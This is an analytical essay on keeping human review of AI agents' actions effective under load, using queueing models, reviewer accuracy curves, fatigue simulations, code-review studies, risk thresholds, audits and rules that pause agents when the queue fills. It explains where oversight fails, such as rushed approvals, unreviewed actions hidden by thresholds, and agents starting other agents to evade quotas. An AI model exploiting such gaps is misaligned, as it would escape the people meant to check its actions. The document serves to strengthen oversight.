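If a wrong action costs $180 and repeating a good one costs $20, group reversal is worthwhile when more than 10% of the actions are wrong. If 900 of the 3,000 actions are wrong, reversing all 3,000 prevents $162,000 of losses, but repeating the 2,100 good ones costs $42,000.

A narrower group would avoid most of that damage. If the 900 errors are all invoices in foreign currencies, the team can reverse those and leave the rest, but only if the records show each action's type and the instruction or update that led to it. A group defined by time alone would also include unrelated actions that arrived during the burst. Rules sometimes forbid reversing correct actions. Under Nacha's rules for US bank transfers, for example, a company couldn't recall a batch of mostly correct payments as a precaution.

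Group reversal can also destroy later work, including corrections people have already made by hand. A trial on a few actions would show whether the undo works as intended before the team applies it to thousands.

Reversing the actions also takes time. If software reverses N actions one after another, at u hours each, it must start by T − Nu to finish within the reversal window, T. At 10 seconds per action, 3,000 reversals take 8 hours 20 minutes. With a 24-hour window, the team has to decide within 15 hours 40 minutes, or sooner if the agents are not paused and keep adding to the group.

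Group review also changes how the review orders compare. Under newest first, the team inspects 120 actions from the burst within 24 hours, enough for a useful sample if it picks them at random and early. If the sample reveals a common fault, the team can reverse the affected actions together while ordinary actions still get prompt reviews. It then matters much less that nobody inspects the other 2,880 actions individually. If the burst is instead a mixture of unrelated errors, the team can't tell from a sample which actions to undo, and arrival order with discarding lets it inspect ten times as many of them in time as newest first does.

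## How a backlog changes reviewers' speed and accuracy

Every earlier example assumes that a review takes 12 minutes on average, however many actions are waiting. Real reviewers may hurry when the backlog grows. A hurried team inspects more actions in time but overlooks more of the errors in them, so the share inspected in time becomes a poorer guide to the share of errors caught.

### The value of a longer review

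Bartolucci and Vivo, in *Queue & AI*, write the chance that an error survives a review of length r as

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr).

Here p₀ is the chance with no review, p∞ is the chance that remains however long the review lasts, and κ measures the reviewer's skill. Each extra minute of review helps less than the one before.

If p₀ is 1, p∞ is 0.05 and κ is 0.2 per minute, one error in 20 is impossible to find, and each minute of review catches about 18% of the findable errors that remain. A 12-minute review then catches 86% of all errors, and a 10-minute review catches 82%.

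When 60 actions arrive each hour and each review takes 12 minutes, the team of 10 can inspect only 50 of them. It catches 86% of the errors in those 50, or 72% of all errors. If it cuts each review to 10 minutes, it can inspect all 60 and catches 82% of all errors.

The shorter review is better because the last two minutes add little accuracy. Cutting them from five reviews lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points in each, or 21 points in total, but frees 10 minutes for a sixth review, which has an 82% chance of catching an error if there is one.

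The load is then exactly 1, so with random arrivals a few actions would still expire. If the team discards expired actions, it loses less than 0.1% of actions with a 24-hour window and about 3% with a 30-minute window. The 3% loss lowers the share of errors caught to about 80%.

### When skipping is better than hurrying

Hurrying works here only because the first minutes of a review are the most productive. This may not hold if a reviewer has to work out what the agent was trying to do before she can judge whether it went wrong.

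*Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (Srivastava, Carli and colleagues, 2010) considers an operator who watches camera feeds and makes a series of yes-or-no decisions. It uses psychological models in which accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, staying low until a critical time, then rising steeply and levelling off.

Suppose the operator has N identical tasks and a total time T. Write f(t) for her accuracy after t minutes on a task. Srivastava and colleagues prove that she should give T/m minutes to each of m tasks and skip the rest, choosing the m that maximises

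m × f(T/m).

If the curve has no slow start, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's formula, the best plan gives every task equal time.

If the chance of catching an error follows an S-shaped curve, slightly shorter reviews can miss many more errors. Assume that a review of t minutes catches an error with probability 0.95/(1 + e^(−(t − 10))). A 12-minute review then catches 84% of errors, about the same as before, but a 10-minute review catches just under half. The table gives the share of all errors that the team of 10 catches under each curve.

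| Arrivals per hour | Plan | Each minute helps less than the last | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12 minutes each, skip 10 an hour | 72% | 70% |
| 60 | 10 minutes each, skip none | 82% | 48% |
| 120 | 12 minutes each, skip 70 an hour | 36% | 35% |
| 120 | 5 minutes each, skip none | 60% | 0.6% |

Srivastava and colleagues also study tasks that lose value while they wait. The operator should continue with a task until the accuracy gained in another minute is worth no more than the value the whole queue would lose in that minute. As the loss from delay grows, the best time per task falls to a critical length and then drops straight to zero. For the S-shaped curve assumed here, the critical length is about 12.4 minutes, so a reviewer would do better to skip an action than to spend 10 minutes on it.

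The right response to a backlog depends on how many more errors reviewers catch when they spend longer on each action. Few organisations have measured this. Reviewers may spot at a glance most errors in simple actions, such as a payment to the wrong supplier. In a long chain of code changes, they seem more likely to catch few errors until they have spent some time reading.

### How congestion changes what is worth checking

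Bartolucci and Vivo also let the reviewer judge each AI output at a glance and decide how long to spend on it. The chance that the output contains an error is π, the loss if the reviewer misses the error is K, and a minute of the reviewer's time costs θ. For this calculation they assume that enough review would catch any error, so the chance that an error remains after r minutes is πe^(−κr).

One more minute of review saves about κKπe^(−κr). The reviewer should stop when that falls to θ, which gives

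r = (1/κ) ln(κKπ/θ).

If π is below θ/(κK), even the first minute costs more than it saves, and she should let the output through unchecked.

The cost θ rises with congestion because each minute spent on one case delays every case behind it. Suppose a missed error costs $500, κ is 0.2 per minute, and congestion raises θ from $1 to $5 a minute.

| Chance of an error | Review time, quiet queue | Review time, congested queue |
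|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | None |
| 2% | 3.5 minutes | None |
| 10% | 11.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

The threshold for checking rises from 1% to 5%. The risk left after each review also rises to 5%, because the reviewer stops when the remaining risk equals the threshold.

In the full model, Bartolucci and Vivo calculate θ from the queue, using the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula. Shorter reviews ease congestion, which lowers θ, so they look for the value at which the two balance. In one numerical example, making risky outputs more common while keeping the arrival rate the same raises the threshold from 11% to 33%. A reviewer would then pass unread an output with a 30% chance of error that they would have checked before.

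These are analytical results that rest on assumed inputs and a reviewer who makes the best use of her time. In the model, every minute of waiting also adds a penalty. With a 24-hour reversal window, an hour's delay may do no harm until actions are close to the deadline, so there is less reason to cut reviews short while the backlog is moderate.

### When missed errors return as work

Missed errors can add to the queue if the same team has to repair them. In Bartolucci and Vivo's earlier example, AI assistance shortened the average task but lengthened the wait, because a few tasks came back for long corrections. Their general condition for AI assistance to shorten the wait is

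(1 + c_AI²)/(1 + c_man²) < (τ_man/τ_AI)² × (1 − ρ_AI)/(1 − ρ_man).

The subscripts stand for AI-assisted and manual work, τ is the average human time per task including rework, c² is the variability of that time, and ρ is the load. In the example, the left side is 2.05. The right side is 1.59 at 0.5 tasks an hour, so assistance lengthens the wait, but it rises to 2.21 at 0.8 tasks an hour, where assistance shortens it.

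The test is simpler for an overloaded team, which first needs to bring its average workload below capacity. If 60 actions arrive each hour and each takes 12 minutes to review, the team of 10 would need to cut the average time per action to less than 10 minutes. If an AI assistant halves the review time to 6 minutes but 5% of assisted reviews lead to an hour of rework, assisted reviews take an average of 9 minutes, including rework. The queue then becomes stable if reviewers use the assistant for more than two-thirds of actions. If 10% of assisted reviews led to an hour of rework, the average would be 12 minutes again and the assistant would not reduce the workload.

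Rework can also overload a team that seems to have enough capacity. At 45 actions an hour, reviews take up 9 of the 10 hours of work the team can do each hour. If each missed error takes an hour of the team's time to repair, the team has time to repair one an hour, or 2.2% of actions. If reviewers miss more than that, the team cannot keep up with both reviews and repairs, and the backlog grows without limit.

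If 5% of actions are wrong, the team reaches this limit when it misses 44% of the errors. With the first accuracy curve and 12-minute reviews, the team misses 14% of them, which raises the load from 0.9 to 0.93.

Hurrying would still reduce the workload in this case. Ten-minute reviews would raise missed errors from about 7 a day to 10, but total load would fall to 0.79 because the team would save far more time on reviews than it lost to repairs. A manager who watched only the workload would see an improvement but not the harm to customers from the extra errors.

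Expired actions are more troublesome because nobody has caught their errors. In the earlier burst of 3,000 actions, 1,800 expired even though the team discarded them promptly. If 5% of those were wrong, they would create 90 hours of repairs. If the errors come to light as soon as the windows close, and all 10 reviewers stop reviewing to make the repairs, the work takes 9 hours. The oldest ordinary actions in the queue are already close to their deadlines, so another 405 expire in that time. About 20 of those are wrong, and repairing them takes another 2 hours, during which 91 more expire. In all, about 520 more actions expire before the repairs stop causing new expiries.

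If half the actions in the burst were wrong, the first round of repairs would take 90 hours and there would be about 5,200 further expiries in total, nearly three times the original loss. The team could prevent most of these by putting live reviews first and making repairs only in its spare time. The 90 hours of repairs would then take more than five days, so some of the damage would last longer. A separate repair team could start repairs immediately without delaying live reviews.

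### Tired reviewers

Accuracy may also fall because reviewers get tired. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a guard, a program that decides which of an agent's actions can go ahead and which need a person's approval. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C here is the number of reviews she can do before fatigue begins. She is perfect until then, loses 2 percentage points with each further review and never falls below 20%. Turan ran the simulation on 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to include many hard cases.

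| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the simulated reviewer every action is worse in each case, because harmless actions use up the attention she needs for dangerous ones. Turan says this follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The simulated reviewer also never recovers from fatigue, whereas real reviewers take breaks. Turan labelled the actions himself.

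The curve would matter less at the running example's pace. A reviewer who does 40 twelve-minute reviews in an eight-hour shift, and begins to tire after 25, would be 70% reliable by the last review but average 94% over the shift. A reviewer who approves hundreds of requests a day would spend most of the day at minimum reliability.

Gupta and Srivastava's *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022) models an operator who works fastest under moderate strain and slows down when she is bored or overwhelmed. She can inspect a task normally or with extra care, skip it, or rest while tasks wait. Careful inspection earns a larger reward but takes longer and tires her sooner, which slows her work on later tasks. Under certain conditions, the best policy switches between levels of care at threshold queue lengths that depend on how strained she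 is. The rates at which she tires and recovers are assumed.

Reviewers might also become less skilled over months. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that prolonged oversight of AI systems weakens the abilities it depends on. They cite research on lost skills, reduced vigilance and "approval fatigue", and recommend rotating reviewers and helping them practise their own craft. Their paper reviews existing studies and reports no new measurements. In Bartolucci and Vivo's formula, a loss of skill would lower κ. If κ fell from 0.2 to 0.15 per minute, a 12-minute review would miss 21% of errors instead of 14%.

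### What hospitals show about working under load

*Impact of Workload on Service Time and Patient Safety* (Kc and Terwiesch, 2009) uses operational data from patient transport and cardiothoracic surgery to measure how hospital staff work under load. Transporters finished a trip 30 seconds sooner when load rose by 20%, and surgical patients' stays were two days shorter when load rose by 10%. But the higher pace didn't last. A 1% increase in overwork, meaning a long period of high load, lengthened surgical stays by six hours.

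*Past the Point of Speeding Up* also found that length of stay followed an N-shaped curve as hospitals filled up. Stays shortened over part of the range, then lengthened again when staff could no longer compensate by working harder.

Quality can also drop sharply. Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2015), in *Stress on the Ward*, examined the records of 82,280 patients with serious conditions in 83 German hospitals and estimated that deaths began to rise at a tipping point of 92.5% occupancy. About 17% of patients experienced occupancy above that level in their first week, and high occupancy accounted for one in seven deaths among them. The 92.5% figure doesn't apply to review teams, because bed occupancy is a different measure from reviewer load. But reviewers' accuracy might also drop sharply above a certain load, and a manager who tested accuracy only at ordinary loads could miss this.

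If reviewers speed up as these hospital workers did, an overload may never show up in the backlog. At 55 actions an hour, the team of 10 could keep pace by cutting its average review to just under 11 minutes. With the first accuracy curve, it would then catch 84% of errors instead of 86%, and the deadline figures would not reflect the change. At 120 actions an hour, it would have to cut reviews to less than 5 minutes, and the loss of accuracy would be serious even if the queue stayed short.

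### What happened to code review

The closest large-scale evidence on AI output comes from software companies, where developers submit code changes as pull requests and colleagues normally review them before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

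Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
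| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers did at least as much work as before. Because volume tripled, these shares imply that the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by roughly two-thirds and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled.

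The remaining careful reviews also became slower. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge rose from 63 hours to a peak of about 114, and was still about 73 in 2026. The same measure for all pull requests recovered because more of them bypassed this kind of review. AI-labelled pull requests spent about 20% longer in review than others by the same developer in the same month, after adjustment for size.

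He and colleagues found no matching rise in errors. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-labelled work with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures could miss defects that surface later or that nobody traces to a particular change, so the study shows that scrutiny fell but not how many errors got through as a result. The review figures are also trends at one company that embraced AI and deliberately moved review to automated tools. These trends fit Bartolucci and Vivo's prediction that congestion raises the threshold for checking, but don't test it.

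*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no detectable AI use, and that the rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the calculation weighted contributors, which suggests that differences between people explain much of it. But for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Human comments per thousand lines roughly halved for all kinds of pull request.

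*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI in open-source projects received no review or comment from anyone else. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all five agents it studied merged faster on average than human ones, and that those from four of the five drew more comments. The slower reviews at He and colleagues' company are therefore not a general rule. A fast merge doesn't prove that reviewers were careless, because the agents may have had smaller or better-defined tasks.

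In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who oversee coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Developers found agents' code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. This can make a review much faster, but it misses any error that the tests don't cover. The developers also did some of their oversight earlier, by restricting what the agent could do and planning the work with it, which may leave fewer errors to find in review.

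None of these studies measured how the chance of catching an error changes with the length of a review. An organisation can't work this out from its logs, because reviewers spend longer on difficult cases, so long reviews may look less accurate than short ones. It could plant known errors in the queue and randomly assign them to reviews of different lengths. Estimating a 14% miss rate to within 5 percentage points requires about 180 planted errors, which would take 36 hours to review at 12 minutes each. If 5% of ordinary actions were wrong, finding 180 errors by rechecking them would take about 720 hours. The planted errors would have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, and the organisation would need to repeat the test on busy days to learn how much accuracy reviewers lose under pressure.

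## Limiting the queue and pausing the agent

An organisation that runs its own agents decides how many actions they take and how many of those enter the review queue, so the arrival rate λ is partly its choice. Lowering λ can bring an overloaded queue under control without hiring reviewers or rushing them, but the actions left out of the queue still need some other safeguard.

### Risk thresholds

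The simplest limit is a fixed risk threshold. Software scores each action by its estimated chance of being wrong and sends only those above the threshold to reviewers. Suppose agents take 120 actions an hour and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10%. A threshold of 6.25% sends 45 actions an hour to the team of 10, for a load of 0.9. If the scores are accurate, those actions contain 61% of the errors.

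This threshold suits only one volume. If the agents took 200 actions an hour, it would send reviewers 75 an hour, more than they could handle. At 60 actions an hour, it would leave reviewers idle more than half the time while riskier-than-average actions went unreviewed.

The software could adjust the threshold automatically by raising it as the backlog grows. With a 24-hour window, the team can start every review in time if no more than 1,200 actions are waiting. The threshold could therefore rise in proportion to the backlog, from zero when the queue is empty to 10% when 1,200 actions are waiting. Under the smooth-flow approximation, the backlog settles at the level where exactly 50 actions an hour enter the queue, matching the team's review rate.

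| All actions per hour | Errors reached in time, fixed threshold | Backlog-based threshold settles at | Backlog | Errors reached in time, backlog-based threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 61% | 1.7% | 200 | 97% |
| 120 | 61% | 5.8% | 700 | 66% |
| 200 | 41% | 7.5% | 900 | 44% |

The 41% assumes that the team works in arrival order and discards expired actions. If it kept them, the figure would fall toward zero.

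A team that already reviews the riskiest actions first and discards expired ones would catch much the same errors without a threshold, because the low-scored actions would expire in the queue. But with a threshold, the organisation knows at once which actions nobody will review, so it can hold them back or check them another way while they are still reversible.

### Weighing a review against congestion

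Learning to defer is the research problem of deciding which cases a program should settle and which it should leave to people. Much of this work assigns a fixed penalty to each human decision and assumes that the answer comes immediately. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024), revised in 2025 as *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*, Lykouris and Weng replace the fixed penalty with a queue. They model a social network and cite Facebook figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer each month.

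In the model, people view a post for ℓ periods, and it does some harm or some good in each. The AI system sees only the type of post, such as text or video, and keeps or removes it according to the average for that type. A reviewer can find out whether the individual post does harm or good and correct the decision. If relying on the average has an expected loss of r per period, the total expected loss is rℓ for a post that nobody reviews, but only rd for a post reviewed after d periods.

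The rule admits a post to the review queue if

βrℓ ≥ Q,

where Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The left side represents what a review could save, and the right side represents the congestion that another post would add. The scale factor β is 1/√(Kℓₘₐₓ), where K is the number of types and ℓₘₐₓ is the longest lifetime.

Suppose there is one type of post, equally likely to do one unit of harm or one unit of good per period, so r is 0.5. One post arrives per period, reviewers can handle one every two periods on average, and each post lasts 10,000 periods. Then rℓ is 5,000 and β is 0.01, so the rule admits posts while 50 or fewer are waiting. The queue stays near that level, and an admitted post waits about 100 periods, or 1% of its lifetime.

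Lykouris and Weng measure each policy by its regret, which is how much more it loses per period, on average, than an idealised benchmark with the same review capacity but no delays. In this example the benchmark loses 2,500 per period because it can review only half the posts.

| Policy | Regret proved for this kind of example | With ℓ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI only, no reviews | At least rℓ/2 | At least 2,500 |
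| Human only, every post joins the queue | At least rℓ/6 | At least 833 |
| Admission rule | At most 2√ℓ + 1 | At most 201 |

The human-only policy fails in the same way as an overloaded team that works in arrival order and keeps expired actions in the queue. The queue grows until reviewers reach every post too late, and regret approaches 2,500, the same as with no reviewers. Under the admission rule, the 50 waiting posts each lose 0.5 per period, so regret is about 25.

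The regret of both simple policies can grow in proportion to the lifetime ℓ, while the admission rule's regret grows with the square root of ℓ. Lykouris and Weng prove that no deterministic rule in a broad class avoids square-root growth in every case. The guarantee is less useful for short lifetimes. At ℓ = 100, it allows a regret of 21, which is above the lower bound of 8 they prove for the human-only policy.

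The rule keeps the queue short because waiting does harm in every period. If a mistaken action does no harm until its window closes, the reviewers in the same example could let the backlog reach 5,000 posts instead of 50 and still start every review in time.

The rule also needs an estimate of r, which can come only from completed reviews. In an example by Lykouris and Weng, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but the system starts with no data on videos. Text posts last 96 times as long as videos, so their queue is always longer, and reviewers always take from the longest queue. Almost certainly, nobody ever reviews a video, and the system leaves them all up. To prevent this, Lykouris and Weng add a separate queue for posts whose type still has too little review data. It holds one post at a time, and reviewers take that post first.

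Lykouris and Weng support their method with proofs and numerical simulations, assuming that reviewers never make mistakes. They contrast their method with fixed thresholds, which they describe as typical of existing moderation practice. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses the problem of congested experts for language models.

### When the automated system becomes less reliable

The right threshold also depends on how far the organisation can trust the automated system, which may deteriorate when the cases it receives change. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a system that switches at random between reliable and unreliable states. For each task, a controller sees the risk score s, the number of tasks q already with the human experts, and the system's current state θ. It sends the task to the experts if

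c(s, θ) ≥ h + V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ).

Here c is the expected cost of letting the system decide, h is the cost of a human review, and V is the lowest expected future cost from a given position. The difference between the two values of V is the expected cost of the delays that one more task in the queue causes for other tasks.

Wang and Rachev conclude that the threshold rises with the backlog, because each further task adds more delay than the last. One step of their proof relies on the minimum of two convex functions being convex, which isn't generally true, but the conclusion agrees with older results on admission to queues.

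The effect of lower reliability is less clear. Mistakes become more likely at every score, which is a reason to send more tasks to the experts. But if reliability is likely to stay low, many more risky tasks will arrive, which is a reason to save the experts' time for those. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold falls or stays the same if, at every score and queue length, the expected loss from errors rises at least as much as the expected loss from congestion. Their own simulation probably doesn't meet this condition, because a task with a score of zero causes no loss in either state. The threshold still fell in the simulation, so the condition isn't necessary.

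The simulation is weaker evidence of how much money a flexible threshold saves. Ten tasks arrive per minute. Five experts who can each handle 1.2 tasks per minute have a combined capacity of 6, but the paper gives it as 7.5.

| Policy | Average cost | Tasks with the experts | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Responds to the backlog only | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
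| Responds to backlog and reliability | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

The fixed threshold looks poor because it hardly used the five experts, who had an average of 0.22 tasks among them and were idle about 96% of the time. The figure for the fixed threshold suggests that the reported costs are per minute. If so, by Erlang's formula, a lower fixed threshold that sent the experts half the tasks would cost about 22 per minute, which is less than the policy that Wang and Rachev call optimal. No fixed threshold could cost less than a true optimum, so the reported 55% saving shouldn't be used to justify a flexible threshold.

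Their capacity limit is more useful. Suppose an organisation requires people to review every action above a given risk, however long the queue is. If these actions arrive faster on average than people can review them, the organisation must either break its rule or let the backlog grow without limit. For example, the team of 10 might receive 30 compulsory reviews an hour when the agent is reliable and 90 when it isn't. If the agent is unreliable 20% of the time, the average is 42 an hour, which is within the team's capacity of 50. If it is unreliable 40% of the time, the average is 54, and adjusting the threshold cannot help.

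Actions in a stable queue can still miss their deadlines. During an unreliable spell, the backlog in this example grows by 40 actions an hour. If the queue starts empty, new actions would begin to miss a 30-minute window after about 38 minutes and a 24-hour window after 30 hours.

### What a threshold hides

Suppose a threshold sends 40 of the agents' 120 actions an hour to the review team, which starts all 40 reviews in time. A dashboard that counts only queued actions shows 100%, although people inspect only a third of all actions. If a manager raised the threshold so that only 20 actions an hour joined the queue, waits would get shorter and the dashboard would still show 100%, but people would inspect only 17% of all actions.

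The share inspected in time therefore has to include every action that someone might have wanted to undo:

share of all actions = share admitted × share of admitted actions reviewed in time.

This figure can't exceed C/λ, where λ counts all actions. A threshold can change which actions go unreviewed, but it can't raise that limit. Lykouris and Weng avoid the problem in their model by including unreviewed posts when they calculate losses.

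A backlog-based threshold can also hide an overload from managers. In the earlier table, when volume rose from 120 to 200 actions an hour, the backlog rose only from 700 to 900, but the number of unreviewed actions rose from 70 to 150 an hour. Managers could catch this by tracking the threshold and the number of actions below it.

### Auditing the actions below the threshold

Even an accurate count of unreviewed actions doesn't tell the organisation how many are wrong. For that it needs a random audit. If the team of 10 reserves 5% of its capacity, it can audit 2.5 actions an hour, or 1,800 in 30 days. If 1% of the actions below the threshold are wrong, the standard error of the estimate is

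√(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,800) ≈ 0.23 percentage points.

The team would expect to find about 18 errors and could estimate the error rate at roughly 0.5% to 1.5%. At 80 actions an hour below the threshold, that rate implies about 580 undetected errors in the month, give or take 270. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many audits.

A month of audits is enough to notice if the error rate doubles, since the team would expect 36 errors instead of 18. A week of audits often isn't enough, because the expected number rises only from 4.2 to 8.4, and a team that raised the alarm at nine errors would miss the change more than half the time. Rare disasters are even harder to find. If one action in 10,000 is disastrous, a month's 1,800 audits have only a 16% chance of including one, although about six would occur in that time.

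The software has to choose the audit sample at random, but the reviews can wait until the team is less busy, because estimating an error rate doesn't require an open reversal window. Delaying audits keeps them from holding up reviews with short windows. If the team treated audits like any other action, total arrivals would rise from 40 to 42.5 an hour, and the share of reviews that miss a 30-minute window would rise from 0.3% to 1.2%. However, the team may no longer be able to reverse the mistakes it finds in late audits.

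Lykouris and Weng object that reserving a fixed part of human capacity for labelling can waste it, because the amount doesn't adapt to changing arrivals. Their separate queue uses reviews only where the system is still uncertain. The system should learn more from each review this way, but a random sample gives a simpler estimate of the overall error rate and can reveal faults in actions the system wrongly classifies as safe, so an organisation could reasonably use both.

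### Pausing the agent

An organisation can also let every action into the queue and stop the agent whenever the queue is full. This is the only approach so far that can get every action reviewed in time without adding capacity.

The limit is the same as for a burst. If the team works in arrival order at a steady pace, it can start every review in time as long as no more than C × D actions are waiting. The agent must stop when the queue reaches that number, and can resume as soon as a reviewer takes an action from it. The limit is 1,200 actions for a 24-hour window and 25 for a 30-minute window. It works however irregular the agent's activity is, because the agent cannot add an action that would have to wait too long.

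Capping the queue also limits the damage from a faulty update. If an update would cause 3,000 wrong actions at once, the agent pauses after the first 1,200. The team then has a day to notice the fault, during which the agent can take only one more action each time a reviewer starts reviewing one.

If many agents share a queue, each has to reserve a place before it acts. Otherwise 3,000 agents could all see that one place was left and act at the same moment.

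Limiting the queue also limits the agent's long-run pace to the team's capacity. If users request 55 actions an hour and the window is 24 hours, the queue fills after 10 days. From then on the agent completes 50 actions an hour, the most the team can review, and the list of unmet requests grows by 120 a day. An agent that could take 3,000 actions an hour would be active for about one minute in every hour. Pausing therefore brings back the delays that organisations avoid by letting agents act before review.

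A team with enough capacity would rarely have to pause the agent. With random arrivals and a limit of 25, the agent would be paused about 0.5% of the time at 45 actions an hour and 2.5% at 49. These figures are close to the shares of actions that would expire if the agent never paused and the team discarded expired actions. Pausing replaces those missed reviews with short delays for users.

The agent could keep reading files and planning while the queue is full, since these steps have no effect that anyone would need to undo. But pausing partway through a set of related changes can do harm, so it would be safer to reserve enough places in the queue for the whole set before the agent begins.

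### Margins for slow reviews and absent staff

The limit C × D leaves no margin. Even if every review took exactly 12 minutes, all 10 reviewers might start together and complete reviews in groups of 10. The 25th action's review would then end after 36 minutes, so the safe limit for the 30-minute window would be 20. The 24-hour limit would remain 1,200.

The queue limit needs a larger margin when review times vary. If review times are memoryless, an action that joins the queue in 25th place has a 47% chance of missing a 30-minute window. To keep that chance below 1%, the agent would have to pause at 14 waiting actions instead of 25. For a 24-hour window, it would have to pause at about 1,120 instead of 1,200, a proportionally smaller reduction because fast and slow reviews largely cancel out over a day.

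Absent reviewers are a bigger problem for long windows. If two of the 10 call in sick when 1,200 actions are waiting, capacity falls to 40 an hour and the last 240 actions miss their deadlines. Pausing the agent at that point prevents further misses, but doesn't help actions already in the queue. To allow for two absences, an organisation would set the limit at 960.

Planned absences are easier to handle. At any moment, the limit should be the number of reviews the rota allows the team to start within the next D hours. If the team works from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays and D is 24, the limit reaches zero at 17:00 on Friday. The agent must then stop until 9:00 on Sunday, when its new actions will still be reversible when the team returns on Monday morning.

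The guarantee also depends on the order of review. If risky actions can jump the queue, the ones they overtake may expire even though the agent stopped at the limit. When windows differ in length, the team should review the action with the earliest deadline first. Before each action, the software would have to check that the team could start reviewing every action in the queue by its deadline.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* examines, among other failures, oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene. But it is an analytical framework and doesn't test the pausing rule in the field.

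### Longer windows, refusals and limits on review hours

At 55 requested actions an hour, the team of 10 is short by 5 reviews an hour. The table shows what happens to those 5 in the long run under different policies.

| Policy | Actions taken per hour | Reviewed in time | In effect without a timely review | Delayed or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard expired actions | 55 | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Raise the risk threshold with the backlog | 55 | 50 | 5, those with the lowest scores | 0 |
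| Extend the window to 48 hours and discard expired actions | 55 | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Pause the agent at C × D | 50 | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| Require approval first and refuse by default | 50 | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| Limit reviewers to 54 minutes of review an hour | 55 | 45 | 10 | 0 |

A longer window only postpones the shortfall, but it makes temporary overloads easier to handle. If the organisation also pauses the agent, a 48-hour window doubles the limit to 2,400 waiting actions. An organisation can also create a window where none exists by delaying the action. If its software held every outgoing email for 42 minutes, a 12-minute review would have a 30-minute usable window. Correct emails would also go out 42 minutes late, so this suits newsletters better than urgent replies.

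*SARC* recommends refusing actions by default if nobody approves them in time. In its example, an agent needs a manager's approval to place a purchase order for €50,000 or more, and the software refuses the order if the manager doesn't respond within 600 seconds. If the software approved unanswered requests instead, human oversight would disappear when managers were busiest.

The *SARC* test of whether people can respond in time is too lenient because it uses only the average wait. With a usable window of 10 minutes and 45 requests an hour, the team of 10 would pass because its average wait is 8 minutes. Yet 29% of requests would wait longer than 10 minutes if they all stayed in the queue until reviewed. If the software instead refused and removed each request that had waited 10 minutes, about 4% would be refused.

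For a slow queue, *SARC* suggests adding operators or blocking some kinds of action. It also suggests escalating cases earlier, but elsewhere it says a stricter trigger sends more cases to operators and lengthens the wait. A more promising idea is to give the agent a summary of the rules when it plans, so that it proposes fewer actions that need a decision. If this halved the requests from 45 to 22.5 an hour, the team's average wait would fall from 8 minutes to a few seconds. *SARC* reports results only from a simulated procurement task, which it presents as a test of mechanisms, not an estimate of real-world performance.

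Actions that have already happened need a different default. The software could undo any action that nobody has reviewed by the end of its reversal window. But most of these actions would be correct. With the costs assumed earlier for group reversal, undoing them all is worthwhile only when more than 10% are wrong.

*Flow-by-Flow* proposes a cap on review hours to protect review quality. An institution might allow its examiners a combined 100 hours of review a week and carry unfinished work over to the next week. *Flow-by-Flow* suggests comparing past workloads with error rates and setting the cap safely below the point where errors begin to rise. The cap prevents overwork however many actions arrive, but it doesn't limit the backlog. At 45 actions an hour, limiting each of the 10 reviewers to 54 minutes of review an hour would raise the load from 0.9 to 1, so the organisation would also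 have to reduce arrivals.

The paper is about patent offices, courts and journals, which can't easily control how much people submit, so it combines the cap with a limit on submissions per person and a score based on countable features such as length. According to the paper, people can evade such limits by opening more accounts unless the institution verifies who they are. A company would face the same problem if it gave each agent a quota and agents could start other agents. Giving the quota to the team or person responsible for the agents would be safer.

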